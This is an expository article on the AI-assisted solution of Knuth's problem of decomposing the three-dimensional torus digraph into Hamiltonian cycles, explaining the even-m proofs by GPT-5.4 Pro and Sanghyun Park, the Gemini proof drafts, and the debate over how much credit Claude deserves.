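| Cycle 0 | i | j | k |
| Cycle 1 | j | k | i |
| Cycle 2 | k | i | j |

Cycle 1 would always keep its starting value of i. Its return map would consist of m separate loops of m pairs each, as would those of the other two cycles. These loops are the rows. A row contains the vertices of layer 0 that share a value of k for cycle 0, i for cycle 1, and j for cycle 2.

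The exceptional vertices cut the loops open and join them to one another, and GPT-5.4 Pro compares them to a splice. To show that each cycle ends up as one loop, the proof applies the return-map idea twice. The first use, familiar from the odd case, reduces the m³ vertices to the m² pairs of layer 0. The second follows the cycle only through row 0. Between two visits to row 0, the route may make an excursion through other rows. Then:

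**If the successive visits to row 0 form one loop through all its m points, and the excursions together pass through every other pair exactly once, the return map is a single cycle.**

For m = 100, the second use means that one has to determine the order of only one hundred points instead of ten thousand, but one also has to show that the excursions cover everything else.

### Cycle 1 makes one long excursion

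In an ordinary row, cycle 1 starts at k = 0 and raises k by 1 in each round. At k = m−1, according to the table, it bumps i instead of j in layer m−2, which takes it to the next row. Bumping k in layer m−1 then returns k to 0.

The four rows from h−2 to h+1 are different. In rows h−1 and h, layer m−1 uses 210, so cycle 1 bumps j there and must bump k in layer m−2 instead. In parts of rows h−2 and h+1, cycle 1 bumps k in both layers, so k rises by 2. Even with these steps, the table must ensure that the route covers each row before leaving it.

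For m = 8, the visits to layer 0 are:

| Row i | Values of k, in order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 4, 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

After the last visit in row 7, the cycle returns to k = 0 in row 0. Apart from the changed order in four rows, the cycle follows the same plan as cycle 0 of Claude's rule, which finishes each sheet before entering the next. There is only one excursion, which starts at k = m−1 in row 0 and covers all the other rows.

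Row 2 shows how the rule handles even m. Steps of 2 alone would take k through 0, 2, 4 and 6 and back to 0, without reaching an odd number. At k = 6, the rule inserts a single step of 1 to k = 7, and the steps of 2 then continue through 1, 3 and 5. Claude's rule for odd m has no such correction.

### Cycle 2 makes three excursions

Cycle 2 has rows of constant j and usually raises i by 1 in each round. In an ordinary row of the lower half, the cycle has three exits, at i = h−2, h−1 and h. At each exit it bumps both i and j, so it enters the next row at i = h−1, h or h+1.

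The exits in row 0 start three excursions, A, B and C. A enters row 1 at h−1 and B enters it at h. Both points are exits, so A and B leave the row immediately. C enters at h+1, which is not an exit, and runs through the other m−2 points of the row until it reaches h−2. Together, the three excursions visit each point of the row once.

In row 2, C enters first, at h−1, followed by A and B. This time B makes the long trip. The order of the excursions thus cycles from ABC to CAB to BCA and back to ABC.

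The whole journey for m = 8 is short enough to print. Each column lists the values of i that one excursion visits:

| Row j | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, leaving | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2 |
| 4 | 6, 7, 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 3, 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 6, 7, 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6, 0, 2, 3 | 5, 7, 1 |
| 7 | 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 3 | 4 | 2 |
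| 0, returning | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Every row from 1 to 7 contains each value of i once, so the excursions cover all 56 pairs outside row 0. Only the order within row 0 remains to be checked. The cycle goes from i = 5 through 6, 7, 0, 1 and 2. Excursion A then takes it from 2 to 4, C from 4 to 3, and B from 3 back to 5, which completes a single loop through all eight points.

Three excursions can return to three points in six ways, only two of which give a single loop. If A had returned at i = 5, for example, the cycle would have closed after 5, 6, 7, 0, 1 and 2, without reaching 3 or 4. So the proof has to show that the excursions cover every row and also keep track of which excursion is which, through a number of rows that grows with m.

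The result does not depend on the remainder of h when divided by 3, even though the order repeats after three ordinary rows. This is because each of the three middle rows, h−1 to h+1, exchanges two excursions, and together they have the effect of a single exchange. If R is the rotation that an ordinary row produces and X is the exchange, then RXR = X, so a rotation before the exchange cancels one after it. We can check this by starting with ABC. The first rotation gives CAB, exchanging the last two gives CBA, and the second rotation gives ACB, the same as the exchange alone.

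The lower half has h−2 ordinary rows, so it contributes h−2 rotations. The upper half has h−4 ordinary rows, and a change in which entry point comes first adds two more rotations, for a total of h−2. The rotations on the two sides of the exchange therefore cancel in pairs. For every even m ≥ 8, the excursions enter row m−2 in the order A, C, B.

The last two rows contain steps of 2, so where an excursion ends depends on whether h is odd or even. All the table's lines that distinguish multiples of 4 apply to these two rows. When m is divisible by 4, cycle 2 visits the points around the middle of row 0 in the order h−2, h, h−1, h+1, as in the example. For other even m, it visits row 0 in its natural order. These are the two arrangements that give a single loop.

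### Cycle 0 and the status of the proof

Cycle 0 has rows of constant k and leaves them mostly in layer m−1. The permutations 210 and 120 differ only by swapping the directions of cycles 0 and 1, so where i is h−1 or h in that layer, cycle 0 bumps k instead of j and moves to another row. The table for layer m−2 supplies a third exit. Three excursions leave row 0 at j = h−1, h and m−2 and return at j = h, h+1 and m−1.

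Much of the argument is the same as for cycle 2, but the middle rows are more irregular. An excursion can bump k twice in one round and skip a row, so sometimes only two of the three pass through a row and have to cover it between them. GPT-5.4 Pro treats odd and even h separately there. At the end, the proof again finds one of the two good arrangements. When m is divisible by 4, cycle 0 visits row 0 in its natural order. For m = 10, where h is 5, the order is

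0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 5, 9,

and then 0 again.

All three return maps are therefore single cycles, and the rule gives a decomposition for every even m ≥ 8. Knuth called the paper "apparently flawless". For each type of row, the paper states the moves and says that they follow from the table by substitution, but it seldom writes out this routine work. Substituting by hand for m = 8, for all 64 pairs and all three cycles, gives the moves the paper describes. If there were a mistake in a case that first appears at larger m, Ho's tests would very likely have caught it, because the moves have the same form for every m of one type.

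The proof also makes the earlier tests more convincing. Before it, nobody could rule out that the outcome depended on some property of m less obvious than divisibility by 4. The number of ordinary rows changes with m, but the outcome depends only on whether m is divisible by 4, so Ho's 97 consecutive even values covered both cases dozens of times.

### The cases m = 4 and m = 6

The two smallest even cases, D_3(4) with 64 vertices and D_3(6) with 216, don't need a general rule. A list of permutations for all the vertices is a complete proof once someone has checked that each of the three cycles visits every vertex before returning to its start. Stappers's earlier searches had found solutions for both cases.

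Park's separate proof for all m ≥ 3, which comes with a Lean formalization, also handles m = 4 with an explicit solution. Its general construction for even m includes m = 6. So from March on, the claim that a decomposition exists for every m > 2 did not depend on GPT-5.4 Pro's paper alone.

### Aquino-Michaels's simpler rule

The 6 March revision of Knuth's note ends with new rules for both odd and even m, found by Keston Aquino-Michaels. Knuth called the even rule "elegant" and considerably simpler than the one from GPT-5.3-Codex. Aquino-Michaels published the results in the code repository residue, with a 20-page paper, *Completing Claude's cycles* (2026).

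Aquino-Michaels worked with two agents, one based on GPT and one on Claude, that shared their data. (An agent is a language model that runs programs and decides on its next steps.) Stappers and Ho each relied mainly on one model at a time, and Exocija had pasted text between two models. Knuth wrote that Aquino-Michaels's two agents had complementary skills, but he didn't say which of them contributed what. The work also turned up the paper by Darijani and colleagues on arc-disjoint paths, which Knuth had missed.

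Knuth thought the best part of the paper was its analysis of how the joint work had proceeded. He saw "potentially significant implications" for how people tackle new problems, but did not summarise the paper's findings. One successful project could only suggest that sharing data between two models helps. To measure the effect, someone would have to give the same problem to each model alone, with the same amount of computing and the same human guidance. The existing record does not provide that comparison for even m. Claude's attempts came before GPT-5.4 was available, and by the time Aquino-Michaels finished, Knuth's note already contained the division into layers and a complete solution for odd m.

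Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) report in *STELLAR COLOSSEUM* that computer tests confirmed the simpler rule through m = 2,000, but that it still had no proof for all even m when they took up the problem. For a time, only the more complicated rule had a proof.

A proof has to deal with the routes a program produces, and the program's length is a poor guide to how complicated they are. A short rule can produce a more complicated return map than a long table does. The 39 lines from GPT-5.3-Codex are tedious to read, but most rows behave alike, and three excursions passing through them in turn are easy to follow.

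### Two long drafts from Gemini

Lin and Woodruff also wrote a 2026 note on even m with Michael Brenner and Vahab Mirrokni. The note introduces a second simple rule and comes with two proof drafts that Google's model Gemini generated. The draft for Aquino-Michaels's rule has 46 pages, and the draft for the new rule has 75.

Gemini wrote them within Stellar Colosseum, a system from Google Research that has many copies of a model work on parts of one problem. The work proceeds in stages:

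1. Several copies propose strategies for the proof, and others look for flaws in them.
2. A check that Lin and colleagues call the readiness gate decides whether one strategy is definite enough to build on. A central lemma may still be unproved at this point, but its statement and its role must be clear.
3. The system divides the proof into sections and records which sections rely on which others.
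4. Copies of the model write the sections, at the same time where no section needs another's result. A reviewer checks each one, and a section that fails goes back for another attempt while the rest stays in place.
5. A final review reads the whole proof. If it finds a serious error, the system revises the affected sections, or returns to the first stage if the strategy itself has failed.

In most stages, the system starts with 16 candidates and attaches criticisms to each. It then produces eight new versions, each based on five candidates and their criticisms, then five versions from those eight, and finally one. The groups overlap, so each of the 16 candidates contributes to two or three of the eight versions on average. When choosing a strategy, the system sometimes starts with more than 100 candidates.

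A proof fails review if any reviewer finds a definite fatal error, even if the others accepted it. This rule is sensible for proofs about Hamiltonian cycles, because a single wrong connection between two rows can split a cycle into several loops even when every other step of the argument is correct.

Lin and colleagues present the problem as a test of whether the system can keep a very long argument consistent. The two rules are short, but both depend on parity and have exceptional cases at the boundaries, and the proof must handle these cases for all even m at once. Because the system records which sections depend on which, it can correct one boundary case without rewriting dozens of pages.

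GPT-5.4 Pro's 14 pages leave most of the substitutions to the reader. The drafts come from a system that writes and reviews each section separately, which is a good reason to spell things out. Their length therefore does not mean that the simple rules are five times as hard to prove as the complicated one.

Lin and colleagues call both documents drafts and do not report that a person or a proof checker has checked either one. They also warn that in their system's reviews, "failure to find a defect does not establish correctness". In the same paper, they tested the system on 300 theorems from recent theoretical computer science conferences. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model they used for their open research problems, an automated grader accepted 54% of the system's proofs. The success rate for Knuth's problem could be much higher or lower, but the system's finished documents can contain errors.

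The tests of Aquino-Michaels's rule make it very likely that the theorem is true, even if the 46-page proof has a gap. Lin and colleagues report no comparable range of tests for the second simple rule. A reader could start checking either rule by computing its return maps for moderate values of m, which takes very little computer time, and then look for the general pattern in the draft. A proof checked in Lean would remove the remaining doubt, but no one seems to have published one.

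| Rule for even m | Argument for all its values of m | Lean proof | Reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, for m ≥ 8 | 14-page proof by GPT-5.4 Pro | none known | every even m from 8 to 200, and some up to 2,000 |
| Aquino-Michaels | 46-page draft by Gemini | none known | up to m = 2,000 |
| Brenner, Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff | 75-page draft by Gemini | none known | none given by Lin and colleagues |
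| Park, with m = 4 separate | written proof | yes | not needed for the proof |

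## Why even m is harder, and one proof for all m

The rules for even m came later than those for odd m, and the first one needed a 39-line table. Sanghyun Park's proof of March 2026, which covers every m ≥ 3, gives a reason why even m is harder. Swapping arcs between two cycles at a time can turn the simplest rule, 012 at every vertex, into Claude's rule or Exocija's. When m is even, such swaps can never produce three Hamiltonian cycles.

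### Kempe swaps and signs

Suppose two of the three cycles exchange their outgoing arcs at every vertex of some set U. The exchange is called a Kempe swap if, afterwards, neither of the two has two arcs into the same vertex. It is named after Alfred Kempe, who used similar exchanges of two colours in work on map colouring, so Park calls the three cycles colours.

The chain of exchanges in the first section was a Kempe swap between cycles 0 and 1, starting from the rule 012. For m = 4, the same chain is 000, 310, 220 and 130, and it reduces each of the two cycles from 16 loops to 13. The total over all three cycles falls from 48 loops to 42, and no further swaps can make it odd.

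The proof uses the sign of a permutation. One can build any permutation by exchanging two elements at a time. For a given permutation, the number of exchanges is either always even or always odd, and the sign is +1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd. When one permutation follows another, their signs multiply. A loop of L elements takes L−1 exchanges, so a permutation of N elements with c loops has sign (−1)^(N−c).

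**A Kempe swap does not change the product of the three cycles' signs.**

Let P and Q be the maps that send each vertex to the next one on the first and second cycles before the swap. After the swap, the first cycle goes from each u in U to Q(u). No two of its arcs end at the same vertex exactly when the arcs it gains end at the same vertices as the arcs it loses, that is, when P(U) = Q(U). For each u in U there is then exactly one vertex q(u) in U with P(q(u)) = Q(u). Let q(v) = v for every vertex v outside U.

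The first cycle's new map is q followed by P, and the second cycle's is the inverse of q followed by Q. A permutation and its inverse have the same sign, so the two new signs have the product

sign(P) · sign(q) · sign(Q) · sign(q) = sign(P) · sign(Q).

The third cycle has not changed, which completes the proof.

When m is even, the number of vertices m³ is even too, so a cycle has sign +1 if it consists of an even number of loops and −1 if the number is odd. With the rule 012, each cycle has m² loops, and the product of the signs is +1. Three Hamiltonian cycles have one loop each, and the product is −1. Therefore:

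**For even m, no series of Kempe swaps leads from the rule 012 to a decomposition.**

For odd m there is no conflict, because the product is +1 in both cases.

### The odd rules at m = 4

When m = 4, Claude's rule and Exocija's still assign every arc to exactly one cycle, and no cycle has collisions. They fail only because they produce the wrong number of loops. The table below also includes Park's own rule for odd m, which comes later in this section.

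| Rule | Loops in cycle 0 | Loops in cycle 1 | Loops in cycle 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 012 everywhere | 16 | 16 | 16 | 48 |
| Claude's | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Park's for odd m | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Exocija's | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

All the totals are even, but a decomposition needs a total of three.

Exocija's rule fails only on cycle 1, which is as close to three Hamiltonian cycles as the theorem allows. *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph* gives that cycle's return map as (i, j) → (i + [j = m−1] + [j = 2], j − 2). For m = 4, j alternates between 0 and 2 or between 1 and 3. Either way, i rises by 1 every two returns, so each half of layer 0 forms a single loop of eight pairs. In the full digraph, these become two loops of 32 vertices each.

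For all other even m, cycle 1 also consists of two equal loops, so the rule always gives four loops in total. The other two rules do worse as m grows. For m = 100, Park's gives 104 loops and Claude's gives 154.

In a September 2026 paper, Park measures the shortfall by the "cycle excess", the number of loops beyond one for each cycle. When m is even, swaps from 012 always leave an odd excess, so the smallest possible excess is 1, which Exocija's rule achieves. The same holds in any odd number of dimensions.

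### Which layers can change the parity

The product of the signs can also be computed layer by layer, which makes it easier to see what a rule for even m needs. Park labels each vertex of a layer with the pair (i, k), so bumping j leaves the pair unchanged. Each cycle's step out of the layer permutes the m² pairs, and its return map is a composition of m such steps.

The sign of a layer is the product of the three signs in it. For even m, the total number of loops is odd exactly when an odd number of layers have sign −1. A layer that uses 012 throughout has sign +1, and Kempe swaps cannot change its sign.

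This excludes a large family of rules when m is even. If the permutation in each layer depends on a single coordinate, which may differ from layer to layer, then every layer has sign +1 and the rule fails.

To see why, take a layer in which the permutation depends only on i. The layer has m vertices for each value of i. If a cycle bumps i at the vertices with i = 0, it reaches all m vertices with i = 1 in the next layer. It must then also bump i at the current layer's vertices with i = 1, since bumping j or k there would take it to the same m vertices. The same argument applies to each value of i in turn, so the cycle bumps i throughout the layer. For each value of i, one of the other two cycles bumps j and the other bumps k, and which does which can vary with i.

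Kempe swaps can produce any such layer from 012. At most one swap over the whole layer makes the right cycle bump i. A second swap, made only at the values of i that need it, determines which of the other two cycles bumps j. So the layer has sign +1.

The rules of Claude and Exocija both belong to this family, so the regularity that led Claude to its rule also made the rule useless for even m. The result also helps explain why the serpentine in Knuth's account of exploration 21 looked promising only for odd m. The serpentine's choice depends on whether i+j is m−1, which within one layer is a condition on k alone.

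The theorem does not rule out solutions for even m, and Stappers had already found several. Exchanging arcs among all three cycles at once can change a layer's sign from +1 to −1. A solution can also keep 012 almost everywhere, as the rule from GPT-5.3-Codex does in all but two layers. In layer m−1, its permutation depends only on i, which makes the layer's sign +1. Layer m−2, where the permutation is looked up in the long table using both i and j, must therefore have sign −1.

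An odd total number of loops does not guarantee success either, since five loops fail just as four do. Park's construction for even m has this problem for a third of the even values.

### Odd m and the odometer

For odd m, where swaps are enough, Park uses them to find a rule with two special layers:

| Layer | Condition | Permutation |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | k = 0 | 021 |
| s = 0 | k ≠ 0 | 120 |
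| s = 1 | k = 0 | 201 |
| s = 1 | k ≠ 0 | 210 |
| other layers | none | 012 |

Park gets there from 012 with five Kempe swaps. Four are enough:

1. Cycles 1 and 2 exchange arcs throughout layer 0.
2. Cycles 0 and 2 exchange arcs in layer 0 where k ≠ 0.
3. Cycles 0 and 2 exchange arcs throughout layer 1.
4. Cycles 1 and 2 exchange arcs in layer 1 where k = 0.

The second and fourth swaps are valid because the two cycles bump i and j at the vertices concerned, and neither bump changes k.

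Each cycle's return map follows by adding up its bumps. Cycle 2, for example, bumps i in layers 0 and 1 if k ≠ 0, and bumps j in both if k = 0. It bumps k in the remaining m−2 layers, which changes k by −2. The three maps are:

- Cycle 0: (i − 2 + [k = 0], k + 1)
- Cycle 1: (i + [k = m−1], k + 1)
- Cycle 2: (i + 2 − 2[k = 0], k − 2)

The total-shift test shows immediately that all three are single cycles for odd m. Park proves something stronger, which is that all three are the same map in different coordinates. That map is the odometer

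O(u, v) = (u + 1, v + [u = 0]).

This is the counter from the first section, except that the second number goes up when the first leaves 0, not when it returns to 0.

For cycle 2, let

u = −k/2 and v = −(i + k)/2.

Dividing by 2 makes sense modulo an odd m, where it means multiplying by (m+1)/2. The new coordinates determine the old ones, since k = −2u and i = 2u − 2v. On each return, k falls by 2, so u rises by 1. The sum i+k changes by (2 − 2[k = 0]) − 2 = −2[k = 0], so v rises by 1 if k = 0 and otherwise stays the same. Since k is 0 exactly when u is 0, (u, v) moves to (u + 1, v + [u = 0]), which is the odometer step.

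The first seven positions for m = 5 are:

| (i, k) | 00 | 03 | 21 | 44 | 12 | 30 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u, v) | 00 | 11 | 21 | 31 | 41 | 01 | 12 |

In the first row the order is hard to see, while the second simply counts.

The coordinates u = k and v = i + 2k have the same effect for cycle 0, as do u = k + 1 and v = i for cycle 1. These conversions involve no division and work for every m, so cycles 0 and 1 remain Hamiltonian when m is even.

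Cycle 2 then breaks up into m+2 loops, because k never changes parity. If k is odd, it never reaches 0, and i rises by 2 in each of the m/2 returns that bring k back to its starting value. The total rise is m, so each loop closes after m/2 returns, and there are m such loops. If k is even, it reaches 0 once in m/2 returns, so i rises by m−2 in total, which is −2 modulo m. Repeated steps of −2 reach only half the values of i, so there are two more loops.

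### Route E for even m

Since no swaps from 012 can repair cycle 2, Park designs a new rule for even m ≥ 6, called Route E. It uses 012 in every layer except 0, 1 and 2. The main version applies when m leaves remainder 0 or 2 on division by 6:

- In layer 2, use 210 if j = 0 and 012 otherwise.
- In layer 1, use 102 if i = 0 and 201 otherwise.
- In layer 0, use 120 at most vertices, 102 along the line j = 1, 021 along the line k = 0, and 210 along the line i = 0, with a few corrections near the ends of the lines.

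Layer 0 looks like this for m = 6:

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | 102 | 210 | 210 | 210 | 210 | 021 |
| i = 1 | 021 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 102 | 210 |
| i = 2 | 021 | 120 | 120 | 102 | 120 | 120 |
| i = 3 | 021 | 120 | 102 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| i = 4 | 201 | 012 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| i = 5 | 120 | 021 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 102 |

The line i = 0 is the top row, k = 0 is the first column, and j = 1 is the diagonal running down from the right end of the second row. For general m, the permutation differs from 120 at 3m−1 of the layer's m² vertices.

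Layers 1 and 2 each depend on one coordinate and have sign +1, so layer 0 must supply the −1. One can check this in the table. Cycle 0 bumps j at most vertices and so leaves the pair where it is. The other 12 pairs form one loop:

01 → 02 → 03 → 04 → 05 → 15 → 10 → 20 → 30 → 40 → 41 → 51 → 01

A loop of even length has sign −1. The steps of cycles 1 and 2 each move 30 pairs in a single loop and leave the other six in place, so their signs are also −1, and the product of all three signs is −1.

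This only removes the obstruction. Park still has to show that each cycle is a single loop.

### From pairs to lanes

Park's proof, like the one by GPT-5.4 Pro, applies the return-map idea a second time. Cycle 2 is the easiest case because its return map has the same formula for every even m ≥ 6. A typical return raises i by 1 and lowers k by 2, so i+k falls by 1. Park records the value of i only when i+k reaches 0.

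For m = 6, the cycle's entire route through layer 0 is as follows. Each line begins at a pair whose sum is 0 modulo 6.

| Recorded i | Pairs (i, k) in order | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 1 |
| 1 | 15, 23, 22, 30, 34 | 5 |
| 5 | 51, 55, 54, 03, 11, 25 | 6 |
| 4 | 42, 50, 05, 04, 12, 20 | 6 |
| 3 | 33, 41, 40, 44, 52, 01 | 6 |
| 2 | 24, 32, 31, 45, 53, 02, 10, 14, 13, 21, 35, 43 | 12 |

After 43 the cycle is back at 00. The recorded values are 0, 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, and the numbers of returns add up to 36.

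These two facts are enough for a proof, without looking at the individual pairs:

**If the recorded points form a single loop, and the returns between them add up to m², the return map is a single cycle.**

Starting from one recorded point, the route passes through all the others before it comes back, and the whole trip takes m² returns. The route is therefore a loop through all m² pairs. Park only has to add up the lengths of the excursions between recorded points, whereas GPT-5.4 Pro's proof has to show that these excursions cover all the remaining pairs.

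For general m, cycle 2 visits the recorded values in the order 0, 1, m−1, m−2, …, 2. The numbers of returns are 1 from the value 0, m−1 from 1, 2m from 2, and m from each of the other m−3 values. The total is

1 + (m−1) + 2m + (m−3)m = m².

In cycle 1, the typical return instead raises both i and k by 1, so i−k stays constant and the cycle runs along one of m parallel lanes. At the exceptional pairs, k stays the same while i rises by 1 or 2, which moves the cycle up by that many lanes. Park calls these steps stalls.

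Here the record is the lane number each time k returns to 0. For m = 6, starting in lane 2, the route is

20 → 31 → 42 → 53 → 04 → 14 → 34 → 45 → 50.

The stall at 04 raises the lane by 1 and the stall at 14 raises it by 2, so the cycle arrives in lane 5. This takes eight returns, six to bring k around to 0 and two for the stalls.

The same thing happens from most lanes when m is larger. The cycle meets one stall of each kind, in either order, and moves from lane x to lane x+3 in m+2 returns. There are four exceptions: lane 0 leads to lane 2, lane m−3 to lane 1, lane m−2 to lane 0, and lane m−1 to lane 3. With the return times of these four lanes included, the total is again m².

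### Splicing the lanes together

Steps of 3 divide the lanes into three strands, starting at lanes 0, 1 and 3. Each strand ends at one of the last three lanes, and the exceptional rules connect that end to the start of a strand. The first three cases are:

| m | Strand from 0 | Strand from 1 | Strand from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0, 2, 5, then to 3 | 1, 4, then to 0 | 3, then to 1 |
| 8 | 0, 2, 5, then to 1 | 1, 4, 7, then to 3 | 3, 6, then to 0 |
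| 10 | 0, 2, 5, 8, then to 0 | 1, 4, 7, then to 1 | 3, 6, 9, then to 3 |

For m = 6 and m = 8, the strands join into one loop. For m = 10, each strand returns to its own start, and cycle 1 has three loops. Increasing m by 6 lengthens each strand by two lanes but doesn't change how the strands connect, so these three cases represent all even m ≥ 6.

For m = 10, two of the cycles are still Hamiltonian, but the third splits into three loops. That makes five loops in all, so an odd total does not guarantee that all three cycles are Hamiltonian. The failure comes from steps of 3, not from signs.

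Park therefore uses a second version of Route E when m leaves remainder 4 on division by 6. It changes layer 0 along another line, i = 1, where most vertices now use 210, and adjusts some vertices near the ends of the lines. Cycle 1 then meets more stalls. In most cases, it moves from an even lane x to x+2 and from an odd lane x to x+6. For m = 10 it visits the lanes in the order

0, 2, 5, 1, 3, 9, 7, 4, 6, 8,

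and then returns to 0.

The connections go wrong at the ends of the strands, but the repaired rule needs more than a few changes there. Park checks this by removing the added vertices while keeping the rule's other corrections. Two different lanes then lead to the same lane, in both cycle 1 and cycle 0, so the rule no longer gives valid cycles.

Cycle 0 has a typical return of (i−2, k+1), so its lane number is i+2k. In the main version of Route E, it usually moves up by two lanes between visits to k = 0. Steps of 2 were what broke the odd rules for even m, but here the exceptional lanes provide a way across. For m = 8 the order is

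0, 6, 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 7.

The cycle finishes the odd lanes from 1 to 5, crosses to lane 2, and goes through the even lanes, then the final odd lane, 7. For larger m in the main version, the odd and even runs get longer but the crossings stay the same.

When m leaves remainder 4 on division by 6, the usual move is four lanes, which leaves four pieces to join. Their order depends on the remainder of m on division by 12. In every case Park identifies where each piece ends and which piece comes next, so we only need to follow two, three or four connections, however large m is.

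### The case m = 4 and the Lean proof

Route E starts at m = 6, so for m = 4 Park prints a table with the permutation at each of the 64 vertices. In September, Park replaced both with a three-dimensional construction for all even m ≥ 4.

Park's Lean formalization covers the conversion to the odometer for odd m and the Route E construction for even m. It compiles against Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Park does not list m = 4 among the cases the formalization covers, and supplies a short Python program that checks the table for that case. Other programs compare the formulas for Route E with the actual routes at particular values of m, but the written proof does not rely on them. Park used language models to help with writing and coding, and reports having verified all the mathematics.

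The Lean check is more valuable for even m than for odd m. The odd proof has a small table and three changes of coordinates, and a reader can verify it in a few minutes. The even proof follows routes in more than thirty cases, many of which concern a single lane near the end of the range.

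## Reception and the dispute over credit

Many readers in March 2026 saw only the first paragraph of Knuth's note. He opens it with "Shock! Shock!" and writes that he will have to revise his opinions about "generative AI" one of these days. He had set out those opinions three years earlier, after an experiment with ChatGPT.

### Knuth's twenty questions

In April 2023 Knuth was corresponding with Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the mathematical software Mathematica. He thought of 20 questions for ChatGPT and asked a graduate student to submit them. He only wanted to see what form the answers would take. For example, he asked for a sonnet that was also a haiku, and whether the NASDAQ would rise on Saturday.

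Knuth (2023) judged ChatGPT's prose better than 99% of what people write, but many of the facts were wrong. ChatGPT said that Leon Uris's novel *The Haj* has 51 chapters and an epilogue, when it has 77 chapters and no epilogue. It did not know that stock markets close on Saturdays. Knuth also asked why Mathematica gives the wrong value for a certain binomial coefficient. ChatGPT replied that Mathematica incorrectly returns 0, but Mathematica returned 1, and Knuth considers 0 correct. He was struck by how believable the confident tone made the invented details of *The Haj*.

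Knuth told Wolfram that he would leave research on language models to others and work on "concepts that are authentic and trustworthy". He wrote that the topic was too important to ignore completely but "emphatically not for me", and he asked Wolfram to reply only about binomial coefficients. A month later Wolfram gave GPT-4 one of Knuth's programming questions, and it returned a one-line function that Knuth called the best possible answer.

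None of the 20 questions asked for new mathematics, and ChatGPT could not run programs to test its answers. Claude could in the 2026 session, and this suited Knuth's problem because a program can detect a false decomposition by following the three cycles. Catching a false statement about *The Haj*, by contrast, requires a copy of the book.

In August 2025, Hacker News readers discussed Knuth's old ChatGPT experiment in the thread *Knuth on ChatGPT*. One reported that ChatGPT 5 Pro answered the binomial question better, and another wished for an update from Knuth. Knuth provided one six months later in the note on Claude's rule.

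### Knuth's statements in 2026

In the note, Knuth called the result a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving". In *Recent News* on his website, Knuth (2026) listed it as the first time AI had greatly surprised him. In the revision of 6 March, he asked readers not to write to him about the subject and to work with each other instead. He wanted to return to his book, which would contain stories he was "much more qualified to write than stories about LLMs".

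In May, Knuth reported that GPT-5.4, guided by Stappers and Tomas Rokicki, had found three improvements to his 2020 note *Signed Skeletons*. A reader, Soojin Nam, used Claude to find a serious bug in SPIDERS, a program Knuth had put online more than twenty years earlier.

The abstract of Knuth's 3 December lecture at Stanford, "Claude and The Art of Computer Programming", comes closest to a revised opinion. According to Stanford's *Donald Knuth’s Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026), the new AI tools had been "unreliable a year ago" and were becoming "amazingly helpful".

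Knuth has long paid readers for each error they find in his books, and he checks every report himself. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) announced that he would not look at reports submitted after 25 November until he had posted updated lists of the known errors. Readers using language models were sending reports faster than he could read them, and a random sample suggested that the vast majority of the recent ones repeated earlier reports. Faisal (2026), in *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks*, writes that Knuth's lecture mentioned single emails listing more than 200 errors and as many as 300 reports in a day. Knuth complained about the number of reports and the repetition, not about their accuracy, and he told the audience that an AI agent had found a deeper error in one of his proofs and suggested a repair.

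### Did the opening overstate Claude's part?

The note's first paragraph spread without the five pages that explain it. Willison (2026) posted it on 3 March, and Daring Fireball's *Donald Knuth on Claude Opus Solving a Computer Science Problem* (2026) repeated it five days later, but neither added anything about what Claude had done. Rosendahl also quoted it, but was most struck that Knuth had taken the time to write and revise a six-page paper.

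Readers began to argue about credit on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. One commenter in the thread about Knuth's note called its introduction misleading, saying that Claude had only generated example solutions and Knuth had "manually generalized that to a formal proof". Another summarised the session as Claude's explorations "with careful human guidance". A third dismissed the result as part of Claude's training data. Later that month, Kadin2048 (2026) complained on the social network Mastodon about "breathless articles" and described Claude's part as "pretty mechanistic".

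Others in the thread defended the introduction. One argued that Knuth regarded the construction itself as the solution, and that Claude had therefore solved the problem even though a proof was still to come. Another was most impressed that Claude went back to an earlier result and found the pattern in it.

The first complaint gets the order of events wrong. Claude generated examples, but it also generalised them into a program for any odd m before Knuth heard of the result. Knuth had asked for "a general decomposition", which is a construction, so the wording of the problem supports the defenders.

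The introduction does overstate the result in another way, which the complaint missed. The problem covers every m > 2, but Claude had a rule only for odd m. In the version the thread's readers had, Knuth said even m remained open, but only on the last page. Anyone who read only the quoted paragraph would have thought the whole problem was solved.

"Mechanistic" fairly describes the depth-first searches and the simulated annealing, but not how the rule was found. Mechanical search had already given Stappers a solution for every m from 4 to 16 without producing a rule. The rule came from noticing a pattern in one solution and guessing how it continued for larger m.

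There is little evidence that Stappers steered Claude to the answer. In the successful session, the only recorded coaching was about the log. His one recorded technical suggestion, the CP-SAT solver, came later, during the work on even m. His help still mattered, because someone had to restart Claude after errors. One session is not enough to show how often Claude would succeed with the same help, or with none.

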